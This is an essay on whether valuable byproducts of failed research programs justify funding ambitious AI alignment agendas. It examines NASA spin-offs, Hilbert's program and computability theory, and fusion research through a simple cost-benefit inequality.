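# Byproducts of failed research programs as a reason to fund complete solutions to AI alignment

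## What the byproduct argument claims and what it must show

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Many research agendas try to make progress on one part of this problem. Others are complete-solution programs, which are organized around solving a whole problem. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, describes one that aims to fully understand how neural networks work. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) sets out another, which begins with basic confusions about what an agent is and ends with an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them.

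Programs like these may well fail, and Gao himself writes that full understanding might not be possible. One argument for funding them anyway is that earlier programs produced valuable byproducts without reaching their goals, so ambitious alignment research deserves money even if it will probably fail. A byproduct here is a result, tool, dataset or trained person that a program produces and that has value apart from the program's goal. Hilbert's program failed to secure the foundations of mathematics but led to computability theory. Fusion research has yet to produce a power plant but developed much of plasma physics. The American War on Cancer fell short of a cure, but molecular cancer biology grew out of it.

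### Three ways to fail

A program can fail because someone proves its goal impossible, as happened to Hilbert's program. The proof is itself useful because it lets everyone else stop trying. A reader's comment under Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), an essay on how alignment research makes progress, gives the CAP theorem as an example. The theorem shows that no database spread over several machines can guarantee all at once that every user sees the latest data, every request gets an answer, and the system survives a break in the network. Engineers who know this choose which guarantee to give up. The comments also include a proposal that a few people try to prove alignment unsolvable.

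A program can run far behind schedule, which is the usual complaint about fusion. Funding continues because nobody has shown that the goal is impossible, and the cost of any byproducts keeps growing. In alignment, a late solution may be as bad as an impossible one, because a method developed after dangerous systems exist cannot help with those systems. In 2022, Shimi had 5 to 15 years in mind and called that a tight deadline.

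A program can also end without producing a theorem because the people involved give up, funders lose patience, or the field moves on to a kind of AI that the program's assumptions don't fit. Programs that end this way are the most likely to leave stranded results, which have little use once the program's goal or assumptions are gone. Shimi expects many of the agendas he admires to change direction or end this way.

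### NASA's spin-offs

The best-known public version of the argument is NASA's case for spaceflight. NASA has published a magazine called *Spinoff* every year since 1976. According to its podcast episode *There's More Space in Your Life Than You Think* (2026), an agency official wrote in the foreword to the first issue that technology transfers had "more than paid for" the cost of exploring space. NASA now makes a softer claim. For the 2026 edition, its administrator Jared Isaacman said that the agency's work "has always delivered returns well beyond the mission itself". Apollo reached the Moon, so NASA presents its spin-offs as a bonus on top of a success. In the alignment version, the byproducts must justify much more of the spending, because they are what the funder gets when the research misses its goal.

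The claim that mobile phone cameras use technology from space research holds up. Around 1990 spacecraft cameras used charge-coupled devices (CCDs), in which the charge from each pixel passes from pixel to pixel, often thousands of times, before it reaches an amplifier at the corner of the chip. Each transfer can lose some charge, and radiation in space makes the losses worse. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) hired the engineer Eric Fossum to improve CCDs, but he ended up developing a replacement. As NASA's *Technology Originally Developed for Space Missions Now Integral to Everyday Life* (2026) explains, sensors made by CMOS, the standard process for computer chips, could already amplify the signal inside each pixel, but they were too noisy for science. Fossum's sensor measured each pixel's voltage before and after the light-generated charge was added, and subtracting one reading from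 the other removed much of the noise. He and a colleague founded a company to develop the sensor in 1995. Manufacturers now make about seven billion CMOS sensors a year.

In *Camera-on-a-Chip* (2013), Fossum, the sensor's inventor, traces the idea of amplifying inside the pixel to the late 1960s. JPL's managers turned down a proposal to investigate such devices because of the cost. Some of the money for the first chips came from a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mostly "under the table". NASA paid for the step from sensor to complete camera on a chip, but the laboratory's CCD specialists then steered scientists away from the invention for years, and NASA began to use it on science missions only 15 to 20 years later. Fossum says the idea worked in 1993, but not in the 1960s, because ordinary chip-making had improved enormously in between. That makes it more likely that someone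 else would have developed the sensor. Other groups had tried again in the late 1980s, without commercial success. NASA's laboratory did produce the sensor that the world uses, but we can't tell from this history how many years its work saved.

Cordless power tools do not hold up. NASA's *Apollo's Small Steps Are Giant Leap for Technology* (2004) credits a battery-powered drill that Black & Decker built for the Moon with having "spawned the development of cordless tools", and the host of NASA's podcast was still listing them among possible NASA inventions in the home in July 2026. Yet NASA's own page of questions and answers about *Spinoff*, archived in 2009, gives a flat no. Black & Decker unveiled the first cordless tool in 1961, and its space work began in the middle of that decade. The work did lead to the Dustbuster, a small cordless vacuum cleaner, and to cordless medical instruments,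 so there is a true claim here, a good deal smaller than the one people repeat. (Tang, Teflon and Velcro, the most popular examples of all, are older than their use in space; both NASA and the American Institute of Physics disown them.)

A list of inventions does not give a rate of return, and NASA commissioned a study to estimate one. Evans (1976), of the forecasting firm Chase Econometric Associates, estimated how NASA's research spending related to national productivity and used the result in a model of the American economy. Evans's main finding was that a sustained $1 billion increase in spending would raise real gross national product by $23 billion by 1984. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the study in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) and found it useful as exploratory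 research but unconvincing about the size of the benefits.

Pike (1995), in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, describes a later study of the spin-offs themselves. The Chapman Research Group, working for NASA, examined the technologies that *Spinoff* had featured from 1978 to 1986 and found over $21 billion in sales and savings. Only about $5 billion of that came from products or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology. NASA's contribution to the rest ranged from small to large. Pike compares the $5 billion with a total budget of about $55 billion and gets a return of ten cents on the dollar. His figure is rough, because sales are a poor measure of benefit to society and technologies that reached the market in those years may owe a lot to earlier budgets. But the drop from $21 billion to $5 billion comes just from asking what would have happened without the program.

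### The argument for alignment, made explicit

Shimi, who wrote his essay as part of his work at the alignment company Conjecture, comes close to making the same argument for alignment. He would not bet on any current proposal, but he wants more work on nearly all of them. For each of several agendas, he describes a doubt he has and something valuable he sees. One of these agendas is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Shimi worries that it does not address the crucial problem of inferring human values, but he thinks its mathematics is powerful enough to expect progress. His historical examples include the birth of computer science out of what he calls "the arid debate over the foundations of mathematics".

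In a related argument, Wentworth says he expects even partial progress on understanding agency to be worth far more than extra effort on anything else. He recalls that failed attempts to build amplifiers produced the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he thinks his own research on abstraction should yield tools for interpreting neural networks along the way. But he also gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time, so he was not defending a plan he thought would probably fail. Gao offers a different defence, describing research as a matter of "big bets with big payoffs". That is a reason to care about success, however unlikely, and has little to do with what a failed program leaves behind.

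None of the three states the byproduct argument in full. Put together from their remarks and from the historical cases, a fair version would run like this:

1. Programs that set out to solve a whole problem often leave valuable byproducts when they fail.
2. The programs cause these byproducts, which would otherwise have come much later or never.
3. Complete-solution programs in alignment will do likewise, and their byproducts will reach people who can use them, early enough to matter, and will do more good than harm.
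4. Together with the chance of success, those byproducts are worth more than anything the same money and people would produce elsewhere.
5. Therefore a funder should support complete-solution programs in alignment even when they will probably fail.

Historical evidence can support the claims about how often failed programs leave byproducts and what causes those byproducts. The conclusion also depends on a comparison with other uses of the money, which history alone cannot support.

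The word "valuable" is also ambiguous. Shimi's productive mistakes are valuable for alignment because later researchers correct them, keep a piece and get nearer to the solution. Computability theory did not give Hilbert what he wanted, so it is valuable in a different sense. One reader of the essay replied that ideas which are useful for something are not enough, because "they need to be useful for this". A funder should decide which kind of value matters before counting any byproducts. A general science funder can count the full value of a new branch of mathematics, while someone whose only aim is to make AI safe can count it only so far as it helps with that aim.

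### The inequality

Let p be the program's chance of success, V the value of success, B the value of what failure leaves, and A the value of the best other use of the money. The grant makes sense when

pV + (1 − p)B > A.

All three values must be measured in the same unit and for the same amount of funding. B is an average over the ways the program could fail, weighted by their probabilities, and includes only the difference the program makes.

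If pV is already greater than A, the grant makes sense with no byproducts at all, provided that failure does no harm. That is roughly Gao's position, and someone who holds it has no need of Hilbert or fusion. Byproducts decide the matter only when pV falls short, and then they must satisfy

B > (A − pV) / (1 − p).

As p shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches A. A program that is almost certain to fail must therefore produce byproducts worth as much as everything the best alternative delivers. This is a high bar, and people who say a program is worth funding "even if it fails" seldom mention it.

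A is easy to get wrong because the alternative is usually also research, or another project that trains people and produces tools, with byproducts of its own. The GAO made this objection to NASA's figures in a passage that Pike quotes. It said the results were "not crucial" to deciding how much to spend on NASA, because defence procurement, energy research or tax cuts could have similar effects.

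A little algebra shows how much this changes. Suppose that a program's byproducts, worth b, appear whether or not it succeeds, and that reaching the goal is worth a further S. Then V = S + b and B = b, and the left-hand side of the first inequality becomes pS + b. Describe the alternative in the same way, with a chance q of reaching a goal worth T and with byproducts worth c, so that A = qT + c. The condition for the grant is now

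b − c > qT − pS.

Only the difference between the ambitious program's byproducts (b) and the alternative's (c) matters. If b and c are equal, they cancel, and the choice depends entirely on the goals and the chances of reaching them. Both programs have byproducts, so their existence alone is not a reason to prefer either one. An argument that leaves out c favors the ambitious program for byproducts that almost any research grant would produce.

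The ambitious program may not have the larger share, either. Pike notes that NASA spent about $2.5 billion of its 1978–1986 budget on aeronautics, research aimed at improving commercial products, and that the Chapman study linked over $10 billion in aircraft sales to NASA technology. He is being generous to aeronautics, because these sales are in the part of the total to which NASA only contributed, and he refused to count that part for the space program. Still, a modest and practical project can have large side benefits, so a funder cannot assume that c is small.

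### What a funder has to ask

Estimating B comes down to six questions, and NASA's record already raises most of them.

1. Did the program cause the byproduct? Cordless tools fail at this point, because they came before the space work.

2. Would it have come anyway? If another laboratory would have built the camera sensor three years later, NASA's program gets credit for three years' use of it. The same goes for a byproduct that a funder could have bought directly, and perhaps more cheaply, by paying someone to work on it.

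3. How often does this happen? NASA's magazine has featured thousands of spin-offs, and it exists to publish successes. B has to average over every failed program, including the ones that nobody remembers. A reader of Shimi's essay agrees that many great ideas first looked like garbage, and wagers that a lot of garbage looked like garbage too.

4. Can outsiders use the result? An outside user is someone who builds on a result without sharing the program's goal, funders or staff. Phone makers were outside users of the camera sensor. Wentworth doubts that some earlier alignment theory could find such users. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied agents that make copies of themselves, a subject that ought to interest anyone who works on evolution. But it framed the problem as proof systems that prove things about their successors, and nobody studying evolution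 would choose that framing.

5. Does it arrive in time? The first sensor chips worked by April 1993, and it was 2013 before Fossum could report production of over a billion cameras a year. A delay of twenty years did little harm to the case for spaceflight. It would take up all of the time that Shimi thought alignment had, and more.

6. Does it do good? Fossum remarks that cheap cameras everywhere have raised difficult issues of privacy. In alignment the worry is more serious, because a better understanding of how AI systems work may help people to build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to align them. B would then be negative, and the program would need a higher chance of success to justify the grant than if it had left nothing behind.

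## Did the program cause it? Hilbert's program and computability theory

To credit a program with a byproduct, a funder has to trace the byproduct back to the program. Dates alone can only rule out a connection, as they did with cordless tools. The case for a connection is stronger if the people who produced the result were working on the program's own problem, or if documents from the time show them using something the program had made. Recollections are weaker evidence, especially when people offer them decades later about an invention that has become famous.

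Hilbert's program is a good case for practice because people credit it with both the computer and computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. The evidence that the program led to computability theory is about as strong as such evidence gets, but historians still disagree about whether it led to the computer.

### What Hilbert wanted

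In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor built a theory of infinite sets, and much of mathematics came to depend on it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the theory, taken naively, leads to a contradiction: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Some mathematicians, led by L. E. J. Brouwer, thought reasoning about infinite totalities was unsafe and wanted to give much of it up. David Hilbert, at Göttingen, wanted to keep that reasoning and prove it safe.

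In *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Zach dates the mature plan to three talks Hilbert gave in Hamburg in 1921. Mathematicians would first put all of mathematics into a formal system, which has a fixed stock of symbols, a list of axioms, and exact rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof in such a system is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a rule. Anyone can check it mechanically without knowing what the symbols mean.

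They would then prove the system consistent, which means that no proof in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency proof had to be finitary. It could use only elementary reasoning about objects that a person can survey completely, such as rows of strokes or the symbols of a written proof, and it could not treat an infinite collection as a finished whole. If the proof had relied on the infinite methods Hilbert was defending, Brouwer would have had no reason to accept it.

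Hilbert also wanted a decision procedure, a mechanical method for settling in finitely many steps whether any given statement is provable. His collaborator Heinrich Behmann called such a method a philosophers' stone and imagined handing the work to a machine (Copeland and Fan, 2023, *Turing and Von Neumann*). The problem of finding one became known as the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*.

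Hilbert's group made progress on consistency. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, describes their main method as a way to eliminate the infinite from formal proofs. Instead of "there is a number with property A", they used a term, εA, which stands for a number that has the property if any number does. This takes only one new axiom, A(t) → A(εA), which means that if some number t has the property, so does εA.

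Suppose that someone produces a proof of 0 = 1 that contains a single term of this kind. Replacing the term with 0 throughout turns every use of the axiom into a claim A(t) → A(0) about particular numbers, which anyone can check by calculation. If all these claims are true, the proof derives 0 = 1 from true statements about particular numbers by simple logic, which is impossible. If one of them is false, then A(t) is true for some t whose value is n, and A(0) is false. Replacing the original term with n instead turns every use of the axiom into a claim A(t) → A(n), and all of these are true because A(n) is. The supposed proof of 0 = 1 therefore fails in both cases, and the argument uses no infinite collection.

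When many such terms are nested, correcting one can upset the others, so someone has to show that the corrections eventually end. Wilhelm Ackermann's 1924 dissertation claimed a consistency proof for a version of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, but it contained an error. John von Neumann gave a correct proof in 1925 for a weaker system without mathematical induction. Ackermann then devised a new procedure, and in 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that the consistency of number theory was settled and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary theorem about finiteness.

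### How Gödel blocked the consistency proof

In September 1930 Hilbert gave a speech in Königsberg with the famous line "We must know. We shall know." Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, notes that Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem there the day before. Gödel published his argument in 1931. It applies to any formal system that has mechanically checkable proofs and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and it runs as follows.

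1. Gödel gave every symbol, formula and proof a code number. Whether the number x codes a proof of formula number y is then a question of arithmetic that a calculation can settle. The system can express it as a formula, Proof(x, y), and can prove the right answer in each particular case.

2. Let F(y) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the formula that results from putting the number y into formula number y". F(y) has a code number of its own, say n. Put n into it and call the result G. Since G is exactly what results from putting n into formula number n, G is true if and only if G has no proof.

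3. Suppose that the system is consistent but G has a proof. That proof has a code number, and the system can confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. The system therefore also proves that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, and this is a contradiction. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is true. (It takes a slightly stronger assumption to show that the system cannot prove the negation of G either. Barkley Rosser found a way around that assumption in 1936.)

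4. The reasoning that a consistent system cannot prove G is itself elementary, and the system can reproduce it. Let Con be the formula "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The system proves Con → G. If it also proved Con, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem.

Gödel's second theorem counted against Hilbert's program because all the finitary reasoning that anyone had used in consistency proofs seemed to fit inside the formal systems under study. A finitary proof that such a system was consistent could therefore be rewritten as a proof of Con within the system, and Gödel had shown that no such proof exists. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, saw this as soon as he read the paper, and also saw that the argument assumes finitary reasoning can always be formalized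 in this way. Von Neumann, who had heard Gödel in Königsberg, worked out the second theorem for himself within weeks. He then found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

Zach reports that Gödel found his theorems while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, one of the tasks Hilbert had set. So the proof that the program could not succeed came from someone trying to carry it out.

### Turing machines and the decision problem

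Gödel's theorems left the decision problem open. They showed that some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, but there might still have been a mechanical test that sorts the provable formulas from the rest. Von Neumann had suspected since 1927 that no such test existed, but admitted that nobody knew how to prove it. "Mechanical" had no exact meaning, and although finding one method would show that a method exists, proving that there is none requires a definition that covers every possible method.

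In 1936 Alonzo Church at Princeton and Alan Turing at Cambridge each supplied a definition, and each proved that the decision problem has no solution. Turing had heard about the problem in the spring of 1935, in lectures by the mathematician Max Newman. His definition was the easier one to picture. A Turing machine, in the form that textbooks now use, has these parts:

- a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, with one symbol from a finite alphabet (or a blank) on each square;
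- a head that reads one square at a time;
- a finite number of internal states;
- a finite table of instructions.

When the machine is in state q and the head is on symbol s, the table gives a triple (s′, d, q′). The machine replaces s with s′, moves one square in direction d (left or right), and enters state q′. If the table has no entry for the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

For example, a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only one working state. When the head reads a stroke, it leaves it unchanged and moves right. When the head reaches a blank, it writes a stroke, and the machine enters a state with no instructions and halts.

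Since a table is finite, one can write it on a tape as a row of symbols. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. A machine can also take its own table as input, which is enough to prove that no machine can solve the halting problem of telling, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will eventually halt.

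Suppose such a machine exists, and call it H. Given the table of any machine M and any input x, H halts and answers "yes" if M halts on x and "no" if M runs forever. We can use H to build another machine, D. Given the table of a machine M, D copies the table and uses H to find out whether M halts when given its own table as input. D then loops forever if the answer is "yes" and halts if it is "no".

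D is a machine like any other, so it has a table, and that table can be its input. If D halts on its own table, then H outputs "yes", and D goes into its loop and never halts. If D never halts on its own table, then H outputs "no", and D halts. Both cases are contradictory. Everything in D apart from H is simple copying and looping that a Turing machine can do, so H cannot exist.

In Turing's own version, the machines took no input and printed the digits of a number, ideally forever. *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, an article on what he meant by "machine" before the war, quotes a summary he wrote in French around May 1936. In it, he calls a machine malicious if it ever stops producing digits, and says that a version of Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no machine can pick out the malicious ones. Later logicians recast this as the halting problem.

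It quickly follows that the decision problem is unsolvable. For any machine and input, one can write a formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is") that describes the machine's table and starting tape and is provable exactly when the machine halts. A mechanical test for provability would therefore also determine whether any given machine halts, which no machine can do.

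This rules out every mechanical procedure only if Turing machines can carry out every such procedure. That claim, the Church–Turing thesis, links an exact definition to an informal idea, so it has no proof in the ordinary sense. But Turing added an appendix showing that his definition agrees with Church's, although the two had very different starting points. Church also remarked in a review that a person calculating with pencil, paper and explicit instructions is a kind of Turing machine.

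### Gentzen's partial rescue

Also in 1936, Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for first-order arithmetic, the ordinary theory of the whole numbers. He defined steps that simplify a proof, and showed that repeating them leads to a proof in a form that can't end in a contradiction. To show that the simplification always stops, he gave every proof a rank that goes down at each step.

Whole numbers are not enough to serve as ranks, so Gentzen used ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers: 0, 1, 2, ..., then ω, ω + 1, and later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε₀, and Gentzen's ranks lie below it. A descent from any ordinal, however large, ends after finitely many steps. For instance, the first step down from ω lands on some whole number n, after which at most n steps remain.

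Gödel's second theorem still holds. Arithmetic cannot prove that every descent from below ε₀ ends, because it could then prove its own consistency. Gentzen had to assume a principle stronger than the system he was defending, and it is debatable whether that counts as finitary. In Zach's account, this indirectly brought the infinite back into the consistency proof. In 1940, twelve years after Hilbert had declared number theory settled, Ackermann used the same principle to give a correct consistency proof for first-order arithmetic. His proof used the group's old method of replacing terms with numbers.

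Gentzen's method founded a branch of proof theory in which logicians measure the strength of a mathematical theory by how far along the ordinals they must go to prove it consistent. By 1998 they could do this for strong parts of set theory (Sieg 1998, *Proof theory*). They had also learned that most of classical analysis can be developed in systems that prove no more about whole numbers than first-order arithmetic does, which is a good part of what Hilbert wanted. This work matters most to logicians who still care about Hilbert's questions, and they are less clearly outside users than the programmers who rely on Turing's result.

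Most other mathematicians carried on as before. Glasman points out that set theory remained the foundation of mathematics although nobody had delivered the consistency proof that its defenders had called essential. The failure did little harm because mathematics could do without that proof. A funder should notice the difference from AI alignment, where a developer who deploys a very capable system without knowing that it is aligned takes another kind of risk.

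### A direct link to the theory

Hilbert's program led directly to computability theory. Turing's paper has the *Entscheidungsproblem* in its title, and Church was answering the same question. Both men proved that the decision procedure Hilbert had asked for does not exist, and computability theory began with the definitions they needed for their proofs. The program led just as directly to proof theory, because Gentzen developed his logical calculus to make consistency proofs easier.

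Hilbert deserves only part of the credit for the question. According to Copeland and Fan, the American philosopher Charles Peirce was the first to consider the decision problem in roughly the form that Turing tackled, and his work strongly influenced Hilbert's circle. Hilbert's program added a decade of sustained work. Members of the group solved special cases, and Hilbert and Ackermann's 1928 textbook presented the problem as the main one in mathematical logic. That helps explain why two people who had never met solved it within months of each other.

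It also means that Turing was less necessary than the program was. Church's proof would have existed without him. The logician Emil Post had a similar model of a worker following instructions, and Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, thought that something like the universal machine would have appeared anyway, in large part because of Post. Daylight endorses that account in *Communications of the ACM*. It reduces Turing's share of the credit but hardly changes Hilbert's.

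Hilbert's program is less directly responsible for computer science than for computability theory. Zenil (2021), in *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe*, puts failure "at the origin of computer science", which is partly right. (Zenil also confuses the decision problem with the tenth problem on Hilbert's list of 1900, which is a different question about whole-number solutions of equations.) But Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, describes how people who worked with computers in the 1950s wanted a university subject of their own, which needed a body of theory, and assembled one from logic, the study of formal languages, coding theory and electrical engineering. Turing's paper was among the most important pieces. So the program made a large contribution to computer science, alongside several others that had nothing to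 do with Hilbert.

### The disputed link to the computer

The boldest claim for Hilbert's program is that it gave us the computer. In a 1999 lecture, *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, the IBM mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that the computer was invented to help clarify a philosophical question about the foundations of mathematics, though he warned the audience that he was exaggerating. His evidence was that Turing devised his machines to answer Hilbert and later built real ones, and that von Neumann, who did much to get computers built in America, knew Turing's work very well. Chaitin is wrong, however, to credit Turing with building the first computers in England. The engineer Tommy Flowers designed and built Colossus, the electronic machine that British codebreakers used from 1944.

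Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, has made the case without the warning. In the HuffPost article *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing*, he credits Turing with inventing the stored-program computer in 1936. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Operators of ENIAC, the electronic computer under construction at the University of Pennsylvania during the war, instead had to move cables and set switches for every new job. In the spring of 1945, von Neumann wrote a report on its planned successor, EDVAC, which would hold instructions in memory. Historians agree that this report inspired the first wave of modern computers. ENIAC needed almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, but the machines that followed solved harder problems with one or two thousand, so businesses could soon afford them.

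The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Turing's paper influenced the EDVAC report. For a long time there was little evidence that it did. Copeland could cite a 1946 letter in which von Neumann called the universal machine Turing's "great positive contribution", and a recollection by Stanley Frankel, a Los Alamos colleague, that von Neumann credited Turing with the fundamental idea. Daylight objects that a universal machine and a stored program differ, since storing the program is only one way to make a practical universal machine, and that Frankel was recalling a success story several decades old.

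Then Mark Priestley, a historian who doubts Turing's influence, found a typescript of three lectures by von Neumann on high-speed computing. In the third, von Neumann treats building a computer as a problem in logic, describes Turing's machines, and calls the idea of a universal machine "simple and neat". There is now no reasonable doubt that von Neumann knew Turing's paper, but the two sides interpret the typescript in opposite ways.

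Copeland and Fan read the lecture as a record of how von Neumann arrived at his design. In it, he presents Turing's machine and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's calculus of idealized nerve cells as two systems of logic that could be used in building a computer. He says that vacuum tubes could imitate those cells. Copeland and Fan infer that he meant to build the control unit of a universal machine out of such circuits. They find the same plan in the EDVAC report, which separates the instructions for a particular problem from a general control unit that carries out any instructions it is given. They concede that von Neumann never states the connection in the lecture.

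Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, read the lecture as a teacher using a famous abstraction to introduce his subject. Von Neumann says in it that the analogy with a real computer breaks down, because nobody can wait forever for an answer. The lecture ends before it explains how a machine would control its own sequence of operations, which is where Turing's idea should have been useful. The EDVAC report cites McCulloch and Pitts but not Turing, and von Neumann did not mention universal machines when he lobbied for computers in 1945 and 1946, though he readily credited Turing in his later work on the theory of automata. Haigh had already argued that "nothing" in the report would have been different if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps the notation borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts, who had cited Turing. The report's design has numbered memory locations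 and instructions that consist of an operation followed by an address, and Turing's machine has neither of these features.

They also disagree about the date of the lectures. Haigh and Priestley put them in the summer or autumn of 1945, after the report, partly because a circuit for adding binary numbers resembles one that a colleague sent to von Neumann that May. Copeland and Fan reply that the colleague's circuit would not have worked and that von Neumann's own circuit appears in pencilled notes with a page dated December 1944. Their argument is stronger, but the notes date only the circuit, which von Neumann could have reused in a later lecture. The date matters less because Haigh and Priestley also think that he almost certainly knew Turing's paper before he began the report.

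Copeland's case is stronger for Turing's own computer. Late in 1945 Turing designed the Automatic Computing Engine for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and the laboratory's director wrote at the time that the possibility of the machine had started from the 1936 paper. In a fragment of a draft, Turing describes how he is changing the arrangement in that paper to make it practical. *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* quotes the same fragment to argue the opposite, because in it Turing explains why the 1936 arrangement would be too slow. A prototype ran in 1950, and a company sold a version of it. But Turing had read the EDVAC report before he finished his design, so Britain would probably have had stored-program computers without his paper.

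On this evidence, the computer would have arrived at about the same time if Turing had never written about Hilbert's problem. Groups at Harvard, Bell Laboratories and the University of Pennsylvania had begun building automatic machines without knowing his work, and according to Haigh, the success of the late-1940s projects depended mostly on getting large, fast memories to work. Turing's universal machine may have helped von Neumann see what a control unit should do. A funder can count that as a possible benefit of Hilbert's program but shouldn't credit the program with the computer industry.

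Training is another connection between Hilbert's program and computers, though it gets less attention in this quarrel. Von Neumann had worked on Hilbert's consistency problem in the 1920s. Haigh and Priestley doubt that he took anything from Turing's machines, but they say that his background in logic deeply shaped his approach to computers. EDVAC was simpler and cleaner than earlier designs partly for that reason. Trained people are byproducts too, and both sides accept that von Neumann's training influenced his work. It is harder to say how much of that influence to credit to the program, since a mathematician of his ability would have learned logic somewhere.

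### What a funder can learn from the case

Hilbert's program produced so many byproducts partly because its goal was exact. Hilbert specified what a formal system was, what a consistency proof had to establish and which methods it could use. That precision allowed Gödel to prove that the goal was unreachable. If Hilbert had only wanted to make mathematics secure in some vaguer sense, people could have kept failing indefinitely without learning why.

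Even Hilbert's question was not entirely precise, because it left "mechanical procedure" undefined. Turing and Church had to define the term before they could refute anything, and people who cared nothing for Hilbert's worries later used their definition. A funder looking at an alignment agenda can therefore ask what a proof of its impossibility would look like and which new definitions that proof would need. If the agenda's researchers can answer, their work may produce a refutation that others can use, even if the goal is out of reach. This precedent offers little support for an agenda if nothing could count as refuting it.

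The program also cost very little. It needed a few mathematicians and their assistants, and much of the decisive work came from people outside Göttingen who had other jobs. Copeland and Fan mention that in 1938 von Neumann offered Turing a post as his assistant for $1,500 a year, about what Turing's Cambridge fellowship paid. Twenty people on that salary for fifteen years would have cost $450,000, or roughly $10 million in today's money. The headcount is hypothetical and professors earned more, but even three times that amount would be small compared with the value of computability theory.

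In the funding inequality, A was tiny for Hilbert's program because a handful of academic salaries could not have bought very much else, so the byproducts did not have to be worth much to exceed it. A program that costs a hundred million dollars competes with everything else that money could buy, and Hilbert's results give a funder almost no idea whether its byproducts would be worth more.

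## Would direct funding have bought it? Fusion and plasma physics

Fusion research has cost far more than Hilbert's program. American public spending on fusion since the early 1950s comes to tens of billions of dollars in today's money. Anyone who values the byproducts has to ask whether a much smaller sum, spent on them directly, would have produced them.

To answer, a funder needs an estimate of the counterfactual. The best places to start are what existed before the program and who else was working on the problem, because these suggest how many years earlier the result came. As with NASA's camera sensor, the program gets credit for those years only, which comes to about vd for a result worth v a year that arrived d years early. The credit shrinks if someone would otherwise have ordered the result directly at a lower cost C, because then the program saved only C. Funders can order only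 what they can imagine, so let f be the probability that one of them would have imagined this result and paid for it. The program's credit is then

fC + (1 − f)vd.

Suppose a result is worth $10 million a year, the program brought it forward by ten years, and it would have cost $5 million to buy directly. If f is 0.9, the credit is $14.5 million. If f is 0.1, it is $90.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the credit depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the byproduct.

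### What a fusion reactor needs

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before enough of them fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. The neutrons escape, and a power plant would turn their energy into electricity. The helium nuclei, which carry a fifth of the energy, are charged, so they can stay in the plasma and keep it hot.

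In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the plasma has to be. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. Let T be the temperature in units of energy, and let τ be the energy confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. Fusion then heats each cubic metre with a power of n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The nuclei and electrons together hold an energy of 3nT, which leaks away at a rate of 3nT/τ. The plasma ignites, meaning that it keeps itself hot, when the heating at least matches the leak:

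nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩E).

At 170 million degrees the right-hand side is about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, and radiation raises the real requirement somewhat. A magnetic device typically holds around 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, so it must keep its heat for about two seconds. A laser device instead crushes a fuel pellet to an enormous density for a tiny fraction of a second.

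Wurzel and Hsu explain in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) that density and time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature. In an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, the product of density, temperature and time reached a figure that looks like break-even on the usual chart, but the fuel was at about 30 million degrees and the chart is based on more than 200 million.

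### Failed or late?

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, ran the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than went into the target. The ratio was 1.5, and Wurzel and Hsu report that it reached 4.13 in April 2025. These ratios count only the laser light as input, and the lasers draw far more energy from the grid. Among magnetic devices, the Joint European Torus in England released a record 69 megajoules in one run in 2023. That was 0.37 times the energy put in, although the campaign was not aiming for a record ratio. In 2026 there is still no fusion power plant.

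Fusion is late, and its best results are still improving. It is late partly because planners committed to machines before anyone knew the relevant physics. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev started the international reactor project ITER in 1985. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) points out that researchers did not find the limits on plasma density in such machines, or on how efficiently they can drive a current, until 1988. In 2024 ITER's managers projected its first runs with deuterium and tritium for 2039.

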